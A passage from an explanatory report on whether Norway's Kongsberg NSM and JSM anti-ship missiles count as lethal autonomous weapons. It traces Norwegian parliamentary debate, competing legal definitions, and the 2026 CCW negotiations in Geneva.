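Parliament later took up the general question without returning to the JSM. In 2017 its foreign affairs and defence committee unanimously called on Norway to take international initiatives to regulate "fully and semi-autonomous" weapon systems. *Representantforslag 284 S*, a 2021 proposal to parliament by Lysbakken, Haltbrekken and colleagues, quotes the passage. The word "semi-autonomous" matters for the Norwegian missiles because it could cover a weapon that finds its own target within limits set by people.

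In June 2018 the leader of the Christian Democrats, Knut Arild Hareide, asked what the government was doing to keep weapons under meaningful human control. Søreide, by then foreign minister, answered that Norway doubted whether anyone could develop fully autonomous weapons that would comply with international law, and that weapons that could not be used lawfully should be considered already prohibited. In 2014 she had dismissed the problem because no existing technology raised it. By speaking only of "fully" autonomous weapons in 2018, she again avoided discussing the missiles Norway already had.

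FFI contributed only briefly to the public debate. In 2019 one of its research directors, André Pettersen, told the newspaper *Aftenposten* that the military would not want weapons it could not control, and that he knew of no such projects. According to an article reprinted in *Autonome våpensystemer* (2020), a set of papers from the Church of Norway, he also said that an autonomous weapon might be used, for example, against a warship on the open sea, which is very close to what Kongsberg sells the NSM and JSM to do.

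The defence ministry was more open about the industrial interests involved. In 2020 a government-appointed committee proposed that Norway's oil fund stop investing in companies that make lethal autonomous weapons. According to *Autonome våpensystemer* (Dyrud, Bårdsen and colleagues, 2022), a report by law students for the Norwegian Red Cross, the ministry objected that this could be taken to mean Norway should not buy such weapons either. It also warned that the exclusion could harm Norwegian technology and jobs if Norwegian products became more autonomous.

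Under the 2021 proposal, Norway would lead work on a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, and the government would ensure that Norwegian companies did not contribute to unacceptable systems. Søreide advised against restricting the industry, partly because civilian and military technology are hard to separate. In May 2021 the committee recommended that parliament reject the proposal, but repeated that Norway must work to regulate fully autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, according to Stortinget's *Innst. 492 S*. By 2025 the government's main aim was a legally binding agreement within the CCW, according to a later Stortinget committee report.

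### The legal review

The legal review that Søreide mentioned in 2014 is the most direct way to settle whether Norway may use the JSM as designed. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol, which Dyrud and colleagues quote in full, requires such a review. The duty is wider than she made it sound, because a state must assess a new weapon when it studies or develops it, as well as when it buys it. By October 2014 Norway had been paying for the JSM's development for years, so the duty already applied.

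Norway does not appear to have published a legal review of the missile. Article 36 does not require publication, and a full review would probably contain secret information about the seeker. But a public summary could explain which checks the crew must make before launch, when they must use the data link to stop an attack, and whether the rules are stricter for targets on land.

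## Do these missiles count as autonomous weapons?

Missile engineers call a missile autonomous if it finds its target without help after launch, even though a person chose that target. In the debate over autonomous weapons, arms-control diplomats use the word for weapons that choose what to attack. SIPRI points out this difference in a footnote to its 2017 report. FFI uses the word in the engineers' sense when it calls the Penguin Mk 1 "fully autonomous".

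The NSM and JSM are harder to categorise because they can recognise a class of ship. If a crew fires an NSM at a particular enemy frigate it is tracking, the crew has chosen the target. If the crew tells the missile to search an area and attack any frigate of that class, the crew has chosen only a description, and the missile picks the ship. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes target selection as a gradual narrowing of candidates, in which the operator chooses the category and the weapon chooses the individual object. He therefore thinks definitions should concentrate on how the operator and the system divide the work.

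### Five definitions

Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur who called for a moratorium, defined lethal autonomous robots in 2013 as weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves after someone has activated them, with no further action by an operator. He added that the important element was the robot's "choice" of target. A year earlier, Human Rights Watch, one of the groups behind the campaign for a ban, had described a fully autonomous weapon as "capable of selecting targets and delivering force without any human input or interaction".

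The UK Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition in 2011. It required an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction" and to make sense of a situation as well as a human can. No existing weapon meets this definition. Nicholas Marsh, who wrote the 2014 PRIO brief, considered such a high threshold paradoxical, because campaigners want a ban on the grounds that machines cannot make human judgements, and the definition would cover only machines capable of making them.

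Current US policy, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon in almost the same words as Heyns. It also has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". The directive puts fire-and-forget missiles that lock on after launch in this category if the crew's procedures maximize the likelihood that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. This condition is hard to meet when an NSM is fired at long range on old information. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons more simply, as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention.

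| Definition | Penguin Mk 1 | NSM or JSM fired at one chosen ship | NSM or JSM sent to find any ship of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heyns, 2013 | No | No | Yes |
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | No | No | Yes, unless choosing the class counts as "human input" |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2011 | No | No | No |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| ICRC, 2026 | No | No | Yes |

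These conclusions are interpretations of the definitions' wording, not official rulings. The JSM's data link does not change them, because the test in the definitions is whether the missile can attack without further human intervention, and the link lets an operator intervene but does not require it.

A missile's classification as more or less autonomous is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is to bystanders. The NSM counts as more autonomous than the Penguin, but it can distinguish a frigate from a ferry, which the Penguin's seeker could hardly do.

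### Brimstone and the case for an exemption

Marsh based his brief on a talk he gave at PRIO in January 2014, on a panel with Alexander Harang, who called for a parliamentary debate on the JSM that spring. Marsh's main example was Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile in service since 2005. Its radar seeker compares what it detects with a stored signature, rejects cars, buses and buildings, and keeps searching until something matches. The crew can set it to start searching only after a certain point, or to accept targets only inside a defined area.

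British forces used Brimstone differently in Afghanistan and Libya. In Afghanistan, the rules of engagement required a person to monitor each attack until impact, which ruled out a missile that picked its own target. The ministry ordered an urgent update that added a laser seeker, so an operator could direct the missile to a target. Over Libya in 2011, British forces fired 24 missiles in radar mode at a convoy and destroyed seven or eight vehicles. Britain could therefore do without autonomous targeting when circumstances required it and still use the missile.

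Marsh concluded that Brimstone and similar missiles cross the threshold that Heyns and the campaigners had set. He gave much less evidence on the JSM. He cited its use of a target library and its ability, as advertised by Kongsberg, to identify targets "to ship class level", but did not discuss how a crew assigns the target. He likewise mentioned a version of the French Exocet because its maker advertised a seeker that could "discriminate and select targets at sea".

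If Marsh was right, campaigners would find it harder to win a ban. He thought a ban succeeds only if the weapon is stigmatised for the harm it does and governments believe they can manage without it. Governments can more easily call a weapon essential when it is already in service than when nobody has built it. The campaign would have to either persuade them to give up missiles they already have or write an exemption into the treaty, and Marsh expected an exemption to be a difficult decision. For Norway, giving up the NSM would mean losing a main weapon of its missile boats and frigates, as well as an important export.

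### One ship, or any ship of its class?

SIPRI found that people choose the target for the great majority of guided munitions, which then use autonomy only to locate, follow and strike it. It named a few exceptions, including Brimstone, the NSM and the JSM. SIPRI said the crew gives these missiles an area and a type of target instead of a specific target, and compared them to loitering weapons, which circle over an area until they find something to attack.

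A Kongsberg director, Gary Holst, described the NSM differently in an interview with Osborn (2016). He said the missile can distinguish ships in a group by class and locate its designated target: "It will attack only that target." If this is always true, a person chooses the target and the NSM is semi-autonomous under US policy. As SIPRI describes it, the missile meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

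Both descriptions can be true of the same missile. If only one ship of the class is in the search area, "that ship" and "any ship of that class" mean the same thing. If two sister ships are there, the missile might use the target's expected position to identify the one the crew meant, but Kongsberg has not published how. SIPRI thinks the missile has classified rules for choosing among several targets, which would be unnecessary if only one ship could ever qualify. Holst was promoting the NSM to the US Navy at the time, so his remark is better evidence of how Kongsberg wanted buyers to see the missile than of everything its software can do.

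SIPRI's classification has weaknesses too. SIPRI calls Brimstone the only guided munition with autonomous target selection in service, although the NSM had been in Norwegian service since 2012. This is probably because SIPRI treated the NSM and JSM as a single entry, and the JSM was still in development. In the report's summary, SIPRI also says that loitering weapons are the only offensive weapons known to find and engage targets autonomously, which contradicts its own chapter on Brimstone. SIPRI admits that how people control the NSM and JSM "remains unclear". Its finding is a reasonable interpretation of Kongsberg's slides, but it does not show that Norwegian crews ever fire the missile at a class of ships instead of a particular ship.

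### Does it matter, if the target is a warship?

Someone can accept that the missiles are autonomous weapons and still see little wrong with them. A warship is a military objective by nature, so it is a lawful target in war whatever it is doing. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to limit the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature. An NSM searching for a frigate would seem to satisfy both rules, although many of the frigate's crew may die.

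The situation also has little time to change during the missile's flight, which lasts minutes. The Israeli Harpy NG, one of the loitering weapons in SIPRI's study, can stay up for nine hours. The operator sets limits before launch and, according to SIPRI, has to assess whether friendly forces or civilians are in the area.

This argument is strongest far out at sea. FFI and Kongsberg developed the NSM for coastal waters, where an enemy frigate may be close to ferries, fishing boats and islands. SIPRI found that target recognition in general gets rapidly less reliable as the surroundings become more cluttered and the weather worsens. Kongsberg has published no test results showing whether its claim of a "close to zero" risk to civilian ships holds in such conditions.

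A land target such as a warehouse or bridge usually becomes a military objective because of how the enemy uses it. An infrared image shows the target's shape and heat but not its use, so someone has to make that judgement before launch. Because a person will normally choose the exact building, an attack on land may involve less autonomy than an attack on a class of ships, though it may still put more civilians at risk.

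The hardest objection is that a crew may be unable to verify, before launch, a target that the missile selects afterwards. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. A crew firing at one chosen ship can do this before launch. Sari argues that when the weapon selects the ship, the duty applies to the particular ship selected, so the crew cannot fully meet it before launch. The ICRC takes the stricter view that the operator must finish verifying the target before activating the weapon.

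Under Sari's argument, the seeker of an NSM without a data link would do the last part of the check. Under the ICRC's view, it would be hard to use the missile against a class of ships unless the crew knew that every ship of that class in the area was hostile. This is possible in a war at sea, particularly if only the enemy operates the class. With a JSM, someone could use the data link to check the target or stop the attack, but only if the link worked and that person had a recent enough picture of the scene.

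### The text agreed in Geneva

Diplomats in Geneva spent much of 2026 working on the same distinction. On 4 September, a group of government experts under the CCW adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement. Its definition, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

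Shortly before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out how the group understood the definition. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, he said a system is still covered if people choose a category or class of targets and the system determines which objects in it to attack. The case is different if the people carrying out the attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. An NSM sent to find any ship of a class therefore fits the definition closely, while one fired at a chosen frigate probably does not.

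But the chair also said that the definition depends on what a system is capable of, regardless of what its designers intended it for. An NSM keeps the ability to pick a ship by class even when its crew fires it at one particular ship. The chair's explanation does not make clear whether the missile is therefore always covered, or whether that depends on how the crew plans each attack.

Several delegations had anticipated this difficulty. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that on the afternoon of 31 August, Germany noted concerns that excluding fire-and-forget systems could make the definition too narrow. Ireland called the exception for specific targets a loophole, because the operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer and farther the weapon travels. Brazil had proposed tying the exception to the time and circumstances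 of the attack. The understanding that the chair read out on the last day sets no limit on how old the crew's information may be.

Sari, who also wrote the EJIL: Talk! article, worries that the definition may cover much more than the weapon itself. Earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be "functionally integrated", whereas the adopted text only requires them to operate together. If a patrol aircraft sends target updates to a JSM in flight, as a P-8 did for American glide bombs in the 2025 Norwegian test, the aircraft might count as part of an autonomous weapon system and need a legal review for that reason.

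The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, prohibited only those covered weapons that could not comply with the law of war. For the others, it proposed limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, along with a way to deactivate the weapon in time or a self-destruct or similar mechanism. The NSM could meet most of these conditions easily, since it attacks once and its fuel soon runs out. It is less clear from what Kongsberg has published whether the missile has a suitable way of ending a failed attack. The draft also called for states to review changes that significantly affect how an existing weapon identifies and selects targets, which would include a major update to the seeker's software.

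This kind of regulation gives states an alternative to the choice Marsh described in 2014, because they can include missiles already in service and restrict how crews use them. That may be why Norway can support a text that probably covers its own missiles.

### Norway's position and the November decision

On 31 August Norway joined 38 other states in a statement that Brazil read out, according to the United Nations transcript of the morning session. They considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an agreement that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Denmark, which has ordered the NSM, and Germany, which has ordered the JSM, also signed. Norway spoke separately about whether the definition should refer more explicitly to killing. New Zealand praised Norway's explanation but thought the draft was already clear enough. The adopted version still mentions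 loss of life.

FFI has no visible role in these talks. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists five working papers for the year's sessions, from Egypt, Türkiye, the chair, the ICRC and a non-governmental association. None is from FFI, though its researchers may have advised the Norwegian delegation.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the September text good enough to start negotiations on a treaty, and called the CCW's review conference in November the decisive moment. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed such negotiations before the conference. Norway did not join them, although it had supported the August statement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

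On 21 November the conference agreed to two more years of talks on developing rules, and left open whether the rules would be binding. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". The activists were concerned about armed drones that can strike by themselves, and the article does not mention anti-ship missiles.

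The CCW takes its decisions by consensus, so any member, including the United States, can block a text. The United States has bought both the NSM and the JSM, and its own policy already allows it to class a missile fired at a chosen ship as semi-autonomous.
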